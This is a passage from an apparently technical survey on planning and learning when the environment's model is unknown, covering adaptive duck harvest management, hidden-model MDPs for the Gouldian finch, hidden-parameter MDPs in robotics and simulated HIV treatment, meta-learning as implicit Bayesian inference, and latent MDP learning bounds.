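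Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined an equilibrium for such situations in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2021). The agent's actions are optimal for its belief, and the belief includes only models with the lowest K under those actions. The shares m(s, a) must also match what the actions produce in the real environment. In the duck example, equilibrium requires a mixture of the two seasons. If about one year in six is liberal, the two models are equally close to the truth, and a belief that leaves the managers indifferent between the seasons can persist. The equilibrium resembles the self-confirming estimates that Borkar and Varaiya described, but the agent's model can be wrong even about the effects of the actions it takes.

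### From four weights to continuous parameters

A duck population may compensate for some hunting deaths and not others, so forcing a choice between "additive" and "compensatory" excludes many plausible answers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now estimates the strength of the effect instead. In 2007, it was still computing its strategy from weighted models (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2007). By 2023, it was re-estimating the main parameters each year with an integrated population model (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2023, covering the 2024 season).

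An integrated population model fits several kinds of data at once, such as counts from aircraft and the leg bands that hunters send in. It treats the true number of ducks as unknown and separates changes in the population that the model can't predict from errors in the survey's counts. The four-model method had not fully allowed for these unpredictable changes, which was one reason its weights changed too fast.

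The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the model for mid-continent mallards, which estimates how survival depends on hunting and how strongly crowding reduces breeding. These are the same two questions as in 1995, but each now has a range of possible answers. The Service says the model gives realistic measures of uncertainty. It also used the model to estimate the populations for 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic prevented the surveys.

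Continuous parameters raise the same difficulty as the tank example. If every season has about the same harvest rate, managers can't tell a population with low natural survival from one that hunting affects strongly, so they need seasons with different harvest rates to estimate the effect of hunting. The Service's model uses data going back to 1974, which include liberal hunting rules in 1979–84, moderate ones in 1985–87 and restrictive ones in 1988–93. Those changes provide variation in harvest rates that a long run of liberal seasons doesn't.

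A continuous range of values can also miss the truth if the formula is wrong. For mallards in the West, the Service uses a simple growth equation with a number that scales the effect of hunting. The median estimate of this number is 1.29 in Alaska and 0.57 in British Columbia and the Pacific coast states. The Service warns readers to interpret it cautiously, because the equation doesn't explain biologically how a population would compensate for hunting losses.

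### A falling population and another liberal season

For the 2025 season, the Service based its decision on the spring 2024 survey, which found 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds. The optimal choice was liberal, as it had been for the 2024 season, with 6.22 million mallards and 4.98 million ponds.

Because of this lag, the Service picks the rules for one season before it sees the effect of the previous season's rules, so its calculation includes the package already in force. The Service also now states its objective more simply, as the largest long-term harvest, without the reduction for falling below 8.7 million mallards.

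The Maryland Department of Natural Resources reports that liberal rules were again optimal for 2026–27 in the Atlantic Flyway, where the decision now depends on four other kinds of duck. Outdoor News (2025) reported that the conservation group Ducks Unlimited expected liberal rules in all four flyways.

The spring 2026 survey counted 5.9 million mallards, 11% fewer than in 2025 and the lowest number in over 30 years, according to Ducks Unlimited figures in HuntingLife (2026). This count covers a different area from the mid-continent figures above. Despite the decline, Ducks Unlimited expects liberal rules again for 2027–28. It reports that biologists blame drought and lost wetlands much more than hunting. Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, quotes a more cautious assessment, that a moderate season is now "a couple of steps away".

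In August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) also replaced the yearly series of federal regulations with a memorandum every three years. The first covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). The Service will still review the data and decide on harvest levels every year, and will update the memorandum early if its decision methods indicate a change. The rule does not change the biological approach, so the learning cycle continues.

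### Rival experts and the Gouldian finch

For a threatened species, managers often lack long-term population counts and must rely on experts, who may disagree. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues studied such a case in *MOMDPs* (2012), that of the Gouldian finch, which lives only in northern Australia. Each rival model gives the chances that the population will improve or decline under each management action.

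They call the problem a hidden-model MDP, in which the managers see the state of the finch population but don't know which of a finite list of models governs it. This is the Bayes-adaptive problem with a short list of candidate models, stated in a form that solvers for partially observable MDPs can use.

In an invented example, a finch population is low, and managers have two years to raise it to a high level, where it will stay. Each year they can afford either to improve fire and grazing management or to control feral cats, but not both. Expert 1 thinks that fire and grazing management succeeds with probability 0.4 in any year and cat control with probability 0.1, while Expert 2 thinks the two probabilities are the other way round.

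Each plan has a single probability of success under each expert's model. In the middle row, the managers switch to cat control only if fire management fails.

| Plan | If Expert 1 is right | If Expert 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fire management both years | 64% | 19% |
| Fire management, then cat control | 46% | 46% |
| Cat control both years | 19% | 64% |

If the managers' belief in Expert 1 is b, the first plan succeeds with probability 0.64b + 0.19(1 − b). The success probability of every other plan is also linear in b, and the value function at each belief is the highest of these probabilities. When b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the best plan is to try one action and then the other.

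A plan is represented by a list of numbers, one per model, and its value is their average weighted by the belief. A solver that treated the whole state as hidden would need one number for every combination of state and model. With 100 population levels and four models, that is 400 numbers per plan. A hidden-model MDP keeps a separate set of plans for each visible state, so each plan needs only four numbers.

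The fixed model also simplifies the calculation of these numbers. If a plan takes action a in state s and continues with a plan worth α_s′(θ) from the next state s′, its value under model θ is

α(θ) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ p_θ(s′ | s, a) · α_s′(θ)

If the hidden part could change, this equation and the belief update would both also have to sum over every model that might apply next. With a fixed model, the update is the same Bayes' rule that the print shop used. If the managers start with equal beliefs and fire management fails, their belief in Expert 1 becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 0.4.

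In this example, passive managers would do as well as active ones. They would see no difference between the two actions in the first year and try one. If it failed, they would switch because their belief had changed.

### Why planning is still hard

These simplifications reduce the computation in each step, but the whole problem is still hard. Chadès and colleagues proved that planning over a finite horizon in a hidden-model MDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for one. By contrast, a finite-horizon MDP can be solved quickly if the true model is known.

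A puzzle with switches shows where the difficulty comes from. Each requirement on a list is met if at least one of a few switches is in the right position. The agent and chance take turns setting switches. Only one requirement counts, and it is drawn at random and hidden from the agent. As soon as a setting meets it, the process moves to a visible safe state. If the switches run out first, the agent incurs a penalty.

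This is a hidden-model MDP with one model for each requirement. The visible state is only the switch whose turn it is, its setting if chance has just set it, or one of the final states. As long as the process continues, the agent knows that the hidden requirement is one that the settings so far have not met. It can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if it has a strategy that meets every requirement, whatever chance does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the same as deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

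The number of visible states grows only in proportion to the number of switches, but different switch settings leave different sets of requirements unmet. The number of beliefs the agent may have to consider can therefore grow exponentially. The construction needs a long list of models, so it doesn't show that a problem with four experts is too hard to solve.

Later work has tried to keep the problem small. *Fast-Tracking Stationary MOMDPs for Adaptive Management Problems* (Péron, Becker and colleagues, 2017) computes a lower bound on the value function in polynomial time. The bound is exact at beliefs that put all probability on one model, and it gives general solvers a better starting point. *A Universal 2-State n-Action Adaptive Management Solver* (Pascal, Akian and colleagues, 2021) derives the smallest set of models that a solver needs for any given two-state problem, whatever the number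 of actions. The models then don't have to come from experts, who may all be wrong, but the method only applies to populations that two states can describe.

### Getting managers to use it

A computed strategy can be too complicated for the people who should follow it. *K-N-MOMDPs* (2021), by Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, therefore limits both the number of visible states and the number of plans, and tests this on the finch. The Service had a similar problem with ducks. In 2000 it noted that its method was too technical for some waterfowl managers to participate fully in developing it, and it planned short courses for them.

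Few adaptive management projects have progressed as far as the duck programme. In *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013), Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer reviewed 1,336 articles and found only 61 that explicitly claimed to put adaptive management into practice. These described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them.

Even people within the duck programme have had doubts about its future. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) lists a session on "An emerging crisis for AHM", followed by discussions of culture change and of what limits the method. At the same meeting, the group heard about strategies that change over time, for populations whose dynamics also change.

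## Machines and patients with hidden physical constants: learning what the parameter is

Biologists could write down candidate models for the duck problem, even though the managers disagreed about which ones to include. In other problems, often nobody can write down the models. A robot may have to swing bats of different weights and lengths, and a doctor may treat patients who respond differently to the same drugs. The robot's tasks resemble each other, as do the doctor's patients, but there may be no usable formula for how they differ. The agent then has to learn from earlier cases what the unknown parameter is before it can estimate its value in a new case.

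Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, define a model for such problems. A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards. Each member of the family, called an instance, has its own short vector of numbers w, which completes the transition probabilities:

T(s′ | s, a, w)

Once w is known, an instance is an ordinary MDP. w stays fixed throughout an instance, and the agent knows when a new one begins, such as when someone hands it a different bat. At the start, the agent doesn't know T, how many entries w has, or what those entries stand for.

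### Learning the shared part first

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris split the learning into two stages. The first uses a large batch of data from several instances. For each action and each component of the state, such as a speed or an angle, their method fits

change in state = f₀(s, a) + w₁·f₁(s, a) + … + w_K·f_K(s, a) + noise

The function f₀ describes how the family behaves on average, and each of the others describes how one hidden factor changes that behaviour. The method learns the functions, the number of factors and the components that each factor affects. In the second stage, it keeps all of this fixed and estimates only w for a new instance.

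The second stage needs little data because the belief about w is a normal distribution that follows the same kind of update as in the tank. With one unknown entry and noise of variance σ², each observation adds f₁(s, a)²/σ² to the precision of the belief. If the starting variance is 1 and σ is 0.1, 50 observations reduce the variance to about 0.02 in states where f₁ is 0.1, but only to about 0.67 where f₁ is 0.01. So the agent learns w quickly only in states where w has a noticeable effect.

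Doshi-Velez and Konidaris first tested the method on cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They used data from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then gave the method 50 observations from each of 25 combinations. When it predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity, its squared error was about a fifteenth that of a model fitted to the 50 observations alone, and about a sixth that of a single model fitted to all the data together. Averaged over all four components of the state, the method was hardly better than the single model, because most of the error came from components that don't depend on mass or length.

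One entry of w rose with both the mass and the length, which makes sense because their product appears in the equations of motion. Another followed the mass alone, and a third seemed to correct for extreme lengths. The agent can predict well with such a w without recovering the mass and the length themselves.

In cartpole, better predictions don't change what the agent should do, since the best response to a pole falling left is to move left whatever its mass. But in the second test, acrobot, a policy that works for one pair of masses usually works poorly for another. The agent controls a motor at the joint of a two-part pendulum and has to swing it up. After training on eight pairs of masses, the agent performed almost as well as an agent with the true model by its second episode on a new instance, and was near-optimal by its fifth. An agent that started from one average model took 15 episodes.

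All the test values were within the range of the training values, and the 16 pairs of masses in the acrobot test included the eight from training. The agent planned as if its mean estimate of w were correct, which is certainty equivalence. This is less risky for acrobot than it was for the seller, because the masses affect how the pendulum swings under any torque.

### Knowing the patient but not the territory

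The sum above treats the functions f as known, so once the agent has estimated w precisely, it predicts with confidence even in states where it has no relevant data. To keep the functions reliable, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris needed every training instance to cover the same combinations of states and actions. Engineers can repeatedly put a robot in the same positions, but doctors can't do that with patients.

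*Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) replaces the sum with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its connection strengths. The network takes s, a and w together as input and predicts the next state. The effect of w, and the network's uncertainty about that effect, can then vary from state to state in complicated ways.

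A navigation task shows why this matters. The agent has to reach a goal in a square area, in either a red or a blue instance of the task. In blue instances, the compass directions are reversed and the wind blows along a different axis. The wind gets stronger further from the start. An agent can tell from its first move which kind of instance it is in, but not how the wind behaves in a corner that only agents in the other kind have visited. Killian and colleagues trained the network on one instance of each kind and used it to make predictions in a red one. The predicted variance was three times larger in an area covered only in the blue instance than in one covered in the red instance.

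They then compared the method with a model built from scratch on the new instance, a single average model, a version of the earlier sum, and an agent that learned without a model. The training data covered 500 episodes per instance, and w had five entries in every task. Each model-based method got one episode on the new instance before it computed a policy.

| Task | Training instances | Hidden constants | Data from the new instance | Model built from scratch |
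|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 2 | 1 | Up to 100 steps | Too inaccurate for a good policy |
| Acrobot | 8 | 4 | Up to 400 steps | Needed a second episode |
| HIV treatment | 5 | 22 | 200 steps | Not feasible from one episode |

In the HIV task, the state of a simulated patient consists of six blood measurements. Every five days the agent prescribes one, both or neither of two classes of drug, trying to move the patient from a stable unhealthy condition to a stable healthy one. The hidden constants include the rates at which the virus infects cells and at which cells die. Killian and colleagues' method found a good treatment policy after one episode. The earlier sum-based method came second, followed by the average model. All the methods learned to treat the patient well given enough episodes, but Killian and colleagues' method learned faster.

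This speed depends on earlier data of a kind and amount that no clinic could collect. Five simulated patients with 500 episodes each, at 1,000 days per episode, come to nearly 7,000 years of treatment. Each patient also returned to the same unhealthy condition 500 times. Hospitals instead have data on many patients, with one course of treatment for each. The first episode with a new patient is also a problem, because the agent's policy is untrained and its prescriptions are essentially random for 1,000 days. Killian and colleagues suggest choosing actions that would identify w faster, but they didn't test this.

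### When several things vary at once

Both versions assume that every instance has the same goal. In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let the rewards depend on hidden numbers too, and also tried giving each source of variation its own block of numbers. Three sources with ten possible values each produce 1,000 combinations, but there are only 30 separate values to learn.

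Perez and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with one disabled leg, which earned reward for moving in a particular direction. The agent had to find out both which leg was disabled and which direction earned reward. Seven directions and four legs give 28 tasks, and the agent trained on 12 of them. On new combinations of leg and direction, it did well from the first episode, and equally well with separate blocks or a single one. Separate blocks helped when the researchers added an eighth direction absent from training. However, a programmer who uses separate blocks has to know which sources of variation exist and which training tasks share a value, though not the values themselves.

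Perez and colleagues' agent needed less than a tenth of the data that PEARL used. PEARL also infers a hidden vector, but it learns a policy directly instead of planning with a model.

### Agents that never write down a belief

All these methods keep an explicit estimate of w. An alternative is to train a policy with memory, usually a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, and let training determine what the network remembers. The programmer draws a value of θ from a distribution P(θ), lets the network act for an episode without telling it the value, and adjusts the network to increase its total reward. The programmer repeats this with new values, often millions of times. The adjustments stop after training, so on a new instance only the contents of the memory change.

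Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why such a network should end up behaving like a Bayesian agent. Training maximises

Σ_θ P(θ) · E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T | θ, policy ]

which is exactly what a Bayes-optimal policy maximises when its prior is P(θ). The network never computes Bayes' rule, because the mix of training episodes already reflects it.

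In the print shop, suppose the programmer simulates 1,000 shops, half with a failure rate of 0.1 and half with a rate of 0.3, and each shop runs its machine on the first day. About 50 of the good machines and 150 of the bad ones break. Each of these 200 shops gives the network the same input, so the network has to use one policy for all of them, the one that does best on average. Three-quarters of them have bad machines, which matches the shop's belief of 0.75 after one failure. Running the machine again is therefore worthwhile for the network exactly when it is worthwhile under the solution to the Bellman equation.

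Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on problems small enough to solve exactly. They trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all lasting 20 steps. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal solutions.

Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. For a bandit whose options either give a reward or don't, a Bayesian agent needs to remember only how many times each option has and hasn't given one. They trained a second network to translate between these counts and the first network's memory, and the translated states led to nearly the same outputs as the original states. The match between the memory states is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well.

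*VariBAD* combines the two approaches. One network, trained by predicting the whole episode, including future steps, turns the agent's history into an approximate belief about a short hidden vector. The policy receives that belief along with the state. In a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal, a Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and performs optimally from its second episode. *VariBAD*'s agent performed optimally from its third. An agent using Thompson sampling needed six episodes, because it picks one possible goal, walks straight there and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already checked.

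On simulated walking and running robots, the *VariBAD* agent adapted within its first episode. RL², a network with memory but no separate belief, also adapted within its first episode, but it learned less reliably and did worse on one task. PEARL performed well only from its third episode.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which took the plain approach to a much larger scale. Its tasks took place in a simulated three-dimensional world with partly hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. In tests, it made a series of attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between them. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, its final attempt went better when it was allowed more attempts. On 30 hand-designed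 tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

### What the training can miss

Ortega and colleagues assume in their argument that training could have drawn the true value, θ*. For pure prediction, a Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows θ* by at most log(1/P(θ*)). This bound is about 4.6 if training drew θ* 1% of the time, and infinite if training never drew it.

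Suppose the network from the print shop gets a machine with a failure rate of 0.2. Each run adds about 0.02 on average to the log-odds in favour of 0.3, since 0.3 fits the record slightly better than 0.1 does. On a long enough lease, the network will therefore switch to hand work, even though running this machine earns 4 more a day. Training never rewarded the network for detecting that neither value fits. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general property of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", and proposes changes to training that make agents sensitive to such situations.

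The Adaptive Agent similarly failed a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another. Human players could solve the task, but such situations were extremely rare in the agent's training world. Training on a larger pool of tasks improved its scores on other new tasks, but more tasks don't always help outside the range they cover. Perez and colleagues found that PEARL performed slightly worse on the unseen direction after training on 40 tasks than after 12.

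In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon and Tamar (2022) estimate the distribution of tasks from the available examples, then train on tasks drawn from that estimate, which also covers values between the examples. The number of examples they need for near-optimal behaviour depends on how many dimensions the tasks vary in, whereas earlier bounds depended on the number of states and actions. The shared arrival rate in the queue example gave the same kind of saving.

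Some networks cope with parameter values outside the training range. *DADP* (2026) reports this for simulated robots, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) describes a single policy that races 100 unfamiliar cars in the video game Gran Turismo 7. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) claims, too strongly, that a policy trained under one set of dynamics is suboptimal under any other. The proof concludes that the ranking of actions changes because their values change, but cartpole is a counterexample. The paper also proposes detecting unfamiliar dynamics from the variance of the agent's value estimates, which doesn't depend on that step.

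Training can also fail when P(θ) is right. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), this happens when exploring lowers reward at first and the agent recovers the loss only if it then reliably makes good use of what it finds. Suppose a probe lowers reward by 1 and acting correctly on its result adds 3. A trained agent should probe, but a network early in training might act correctly on the result only one time in five, so probing changes its expected reward by 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Training therefore teaches it to stop probing, so it never gets the practice it would need to use the results, and more training doesn't help. The paper avoids the problem by training one policy to explore and a separate one to exploit.

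### Robots that infer their load and the ground

Roboticists usually train walking policies in simulation, where they know every constant. A common recipe comes from Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021). One network compresses the simulator's true constants, such as load and friction, into a short vector z, and a policy learns to walk with z as an input. A second network then learns to predict z from the robot's recent movements and commands. Outside the simulator, the robot uses only the second network and the policy.

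Unlike in the training that Ortega and colleagues describe, the walking policy here learns with z already given, so it has no reason to make a movement in order to reveal z. If the second network minimises squared error, it predicts the average z over training runs with the same recent history, so the recipe is a form of certainty equivalence. It can still work well because walking gives information about many constants, such as the weight of a heavy load, which affects every step.

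Friction is harder to learn this way. A foot that pushes sideways with 0.3 times the force pressing it down will hold on any surface with a friction coefficient above 0.3. A robot that walks this gently gets identical results at 0.4 and 0.8, so it can't distinguish the two surfaces however far it walks. It doesn't need to distinguish them until it has to run or turn sharply. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) builds on a similar observation by grouping together all values of the physical constants that produce nearly the same motion in the task at hand. The agent learns only which group contains the true values.

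*Learning What Matters* (2026) instead rewards the robot for gaining information about the hidden constants. It treats exploration as a hidden-parameter MDP and adds a weighted term for this information to the task reward. Someone has to choose the weight, as with the information bonuses for the tank.

Researchers still disagree about whether a robot should estimate named quantities or let a network form its own summary. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) argues for named quantities, having found that the general-purpose agent Dreamer did not account for hidden parameters well enough on its own. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) uses both. One network summarises a legged robot's recent movements in its own terms, while another estimates how an unknown load has changed the mass properties of the robot's body. The walking policy uses both results to place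 the feet precisely. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) estimates the overall force on the robot without working out the load that causes it.

*GM-Loco* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to infer the stiffness of the terrain from its own motion and to change how high it lifts its feet on soft, grainy surfaces. *Seeing Through the Feet* (2026) uses what a robot feels to classify friction, stiffness and roughness, then updates the map from which the robot plans its route. The estimate therefore affects where the robot walks and which ground it learns about next. If the robot avoids a patch because it seems slippery, it gets no more evidence from walking there.

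A full posterior over a physical constant is still rare in this work. *Inferring Soil Friction Angle from Robot Foot-Ground Force Histories* (2026) aims to infer one for the friction angle, which describes how well soil resists sliding. A Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, walked along four metres of dry sand and recorded clear, repeated force patterns at all four feet. This shows that a real robot can measure a usable signal, but the tests of the inference method did not use these recordings, so whether the method can recover the soil's properties from them remains open.

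*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) still uses the 2013 idea of adding up learned functions. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance and, on a new instance, recalculates only the weights as data arrive.

Assuming that w stays fixed suits robots less well, since a robot can step from concrete onto sand mid-task. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) therefore looks for changes in the hidden factors while the robot is acting and gives its model the current situation as an input. *DADP* trains with fixed constants but keeps re-estimating them from the most recent steps, and it still performed well on a simulated walker when the friction changed along the way. With a shorter memory, such an agent can detect a change sooner but has fewer observations for each estimate.

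## Short encounters with a hidden type: when few possible models are still too many

Killian and colleagues' agent could learn how patients differ because its training data was sorted by patient, with hundreds of episodes from each. Many services have no such data. An online course, for example, may give a free trial of a few lessons to each visitor, who then never returns. Different types of visitor respond differently, but the people running the course aren't told which type a visitor is or how each type behaves.

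Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, studied how an agent can learn in this situation. A latent MDP consists of M MDPs with the same states and actions, one for each type of user. Each episode starts with a new user, who is of type m with probability w_m. The agent then acts for H steps without being told the type. The parameter θ now includes all M models and their probabilities. It stays fixed across episodes, but the type can change from one episode to the next.

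Within an episode, the agent can update its belief about the current user's type by Bayes' rule, as the print shop did for its machine, but this belief resets to w_m whenever a new user arrives. To compute the belief, the agent also needs each type's probabilities for the next state and the reward, which it has to learn from users whose types it never finds out.

The best policy maximises expected reward averaged over the types. It can depend on the whole episode so far, because earlier responses are evidence about the type. Regret is the agent's shortfall in expected reward relative to an agent that knows all M models but not the current user's type.

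### A lock with three types

Kwon and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with M. Their proof uses a kind of combination lock, which works as follows with three types.

The free trial has three lessons, and the service picks one of ten versions of each. One version of each lesson is the key version, but the service doesn't know which. Visitors are buyers, browsers or critics, in equal numbers:

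- In lesson 1, buyers stay only for the key version, critics stay only for the other nine, and browsers always stay.
- In lesson 2, buyers and critics stay only for the key version, and browsers stay only for the other nine.
- In lesson 3, a buyer who gets the key version subscribes. Nobody else ever does.

| Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Leave after lesson 1 | Leave after lesson 2 | Reach lesson 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
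| Key | Key | Critics | Browsers | Buyers |
| Key | Other | Critics | Buyers | Browsers |
| Other | Key | Buyers | Browsers | Critics |
| Other | Other | Buyers | Critics | Browsers |

Whichever versions the service picks, a third of the visitors leave after lesson 1 and half of the rest leave after lesson 2. Finding the key version of lesson 1 is progress because it keeps the buyers, but the service loses just as many critics instead, so the share of visitors who leave stays the same. Only a subscription is informative, and that requires a buyer and all three key versions.

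If the service tries the 1,000 combinations in turn, it needs about 2,500 visitors on average to get its first subscription. If all visitors were of one type, 30 would be enough to find the key versions or establish that nobody will subscribe.

The lock gets longer as the number of types grows. With ten versions of each lesson, the average rises to 5.5 million visitors for six types and 95 billion for ten. Kwon and colleagues also replace each choice with a branching series of smaller choices, so that extra states have the same effect as extra actions. With S states, A actions and a noisy final reward, learning a policy within ε of the best then takes at least on the order of

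(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. No learning method can avoid this, however much computing power it has.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that for any learner, some fixed, non-random order of types causes regret of order √(K · (SA/M)^M) over K episodes. The same bound applies to games against an opponent who switches between M fixed strategies.

### Learning the type afterwards

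Suppose a survey after each trial reveals the visitor's type. This comes too late to help that visitor, but it lets the service keep a separate record for each type. If a buyer stays after lesson 1, or a critic leaves, the version was the key one. By testing one version at a time, the service finds all three key versions after about 32 visitors on average.

For any latent MDP whose types become known after each episode, Kwon and colleagues prove that regret over K episodes is at most of order

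H · S · √(M · A · H · K)

The number of types now appears only under a square root. The agent plans optimistically, adding a bonus for each action it has rarely tried in a given state with a given type. The plan treats this bonus as a reward the agent earns but can't see, because seeing it would reveal the type. The result assumes the agent has a planner for latent MDPs with known models, and it measures regret against what that planner can achieve.

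### Types that the agent can tell apart

Without a survey, the agent may still be able to infer the type from the user's behaviour. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies types that are δ-separated, meaning that in every state and for every action, the next-state probabilities of any two types differ by at least δ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the two types' probabilities for any event. The lock isn't separated, because buyers and browsers both stay for the key version of lesson 1.

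If the agent knows the models, its best guess of the type after W steps is wrong with probability at most

M · exp( −δ² · (W − 1) / 2 )

For three types with δ = 0.5, this falls below 5% after 34 steps. With a hundred types and the same δ, it takes only 62 steps, but with three types and δ = 0.1, it takes 820. The number of steps therefore depends much more on how similar the types are than on how many there are.

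An agent that doesn't know the models faces a circular problem, because it needs the models to identify the types and the types to learn the models. Kwon and colleagues' 2021 method needs a fairly accurate starting model. In their simulations with seven types, 15 states and episodes of 30 steps, an agent with a good starting model learned as well by inferring the types as by being told them. From a random start, the agent settled on a wrong model and a worse policy.

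They also propose a way to find a starting model, under further assumptions. For three types and seven states, this method used a million four-step episodes and 5,000 longer ones, and it failed when the types were too similar.

Chen and colleagues' method needs no starting model. It keeps every latent MDP that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. From these, it picks the model and policy that promise the most reward, provided that the policy would also identify the type. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes about

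M² · S⁴ · A² · H⁴ / ε²

episodes, so doubling the number of types only quadruples the bound. The episodes must last at least about 10 · log(MS/(εδ)) / δ² steps. Some earlier methods needed episodes long enough to visit every state and action several times.

A minimum episode length like this is nearly unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that if episodes are much shorter than log(M/ε)/δ², no method can learn every separated latent MDP in a polynomial number of episodes. Their proof uses a combination lock problem hidden behind irrelevant signals.

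For example, suppose the service also sees whether each visitor clicks a banner during each lesson. Critics click half the time. Half the buyers click 30% of the time and the other half 70%, so the buyers count as two types. Any two of these three types differ by at least 0.2. But one lesson's banner gives no evidence about whether a visitor is a buyer or a critic, because buyers as a group also click half the time. Two lessons give a little evidence, since buyers do the same thing twice 58% of the time and critics 50%. Chen and colleagues can hide the difference for longer by splitting the types further.

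Episodes may need to be long even if the type eventually becomes certain. Suppose an agent that knows the models can always identify the type within N steps. Chen and colleagues show that episodes of 2N steps are then long enough for efficient learning, but if episodes are n steps shorter than that, learning can take on the order of A^(n−1) episodes. An agent that doesn't know the models needs the extra steps to work out which opening histories belong to the same type, by comparing what happens after them.

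*Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) studies this sorting problem without actions. The task is to recover which of several unknown processes produced each record.

Sorting is easier if each observation can come from only one hidden state. Van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, study such problems with n possible observations. Their agent first acts at random and groups the observations by hidden state, then uses the groups to learn faster. Its regret over T steps grows as √T + n, up to logarithmic factors, if random actions reach all the observations and the hidden states differ enough. In a latent MDP, several types can pass through the same visible state, so grouping the states doesn't reveal the type.

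### A weak hint at the start

If the service knew each visitor's type before the first lesson, it would face M ordinary MDPs and could learn each one separately. In a related problem, the agent sees a new random context before every action. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for that problem that don't depend on the number of possible contexts.

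*Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2024) considers a hint that reveals only a little about the type. Suppose each visitor picks one of three icons when signing up. Buyers pick the star 40% of the time, while browsers and critics each pick it 30% of the time. Among visitors who pick the star, the 40% who are buyers leave after a wrong version of lesson 1, while only the 30% who are critics leave after the key version. The service can now detect partial success by comparing how often these visitors leave after each version.

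If each of the other two types also has its own favourite icon, the service needs about 200 visitors per version to reach average odds of 20 to 1. With three types, that is no faster than trying all 1,000 combinations. But the service can now solve the lock one lesson at a time, so each extra lesson adds to the work instead of multiplying it.

The general condition is that any change in the mix of types must change the probabilities of the hints, by an amount that depends on a strength α. Up to logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate models, regret is then at most of order

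( M⁸ · H⁴ · S · A / α⁶ )^(1/3) · K^(2/3)

The power of two thirds comes from exploring first and exploiting afterwards. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about 1/ε² episodes, and using it for the remaining episodes loses up to ε each time. The total regret, about 1/ε² + ε · K, is smallest when ε is about K^(−1/3), which makes it of order K^(2/3). For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000.

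Kwon and colleagues prove that no method can in general achieve regret below order K^(2/3) until K is exponentially large in M. In their hard cases, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward in each informative episode, however small the improvement it is looking for. The agent can achieve √K regret if it is compared only with policies that ignore the hint. It then uses the hint only to sort the data afterwards, like a less reliable version of the survey.

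### What became of the open question

The 2021 paper left open whether a number of episodes polynomial in (HSA)^M is always enough without hints, surveys or separation. Its lower bound is exponential in M but doesn't rule out a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the episode length H. The general methods known at the time needed on the order of A^H episodes.

The horizon enters this way because the best action can depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with H. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for patients with hidden characteristics, and the number of simulated patients it requires grows exponentially with the length of treatment.

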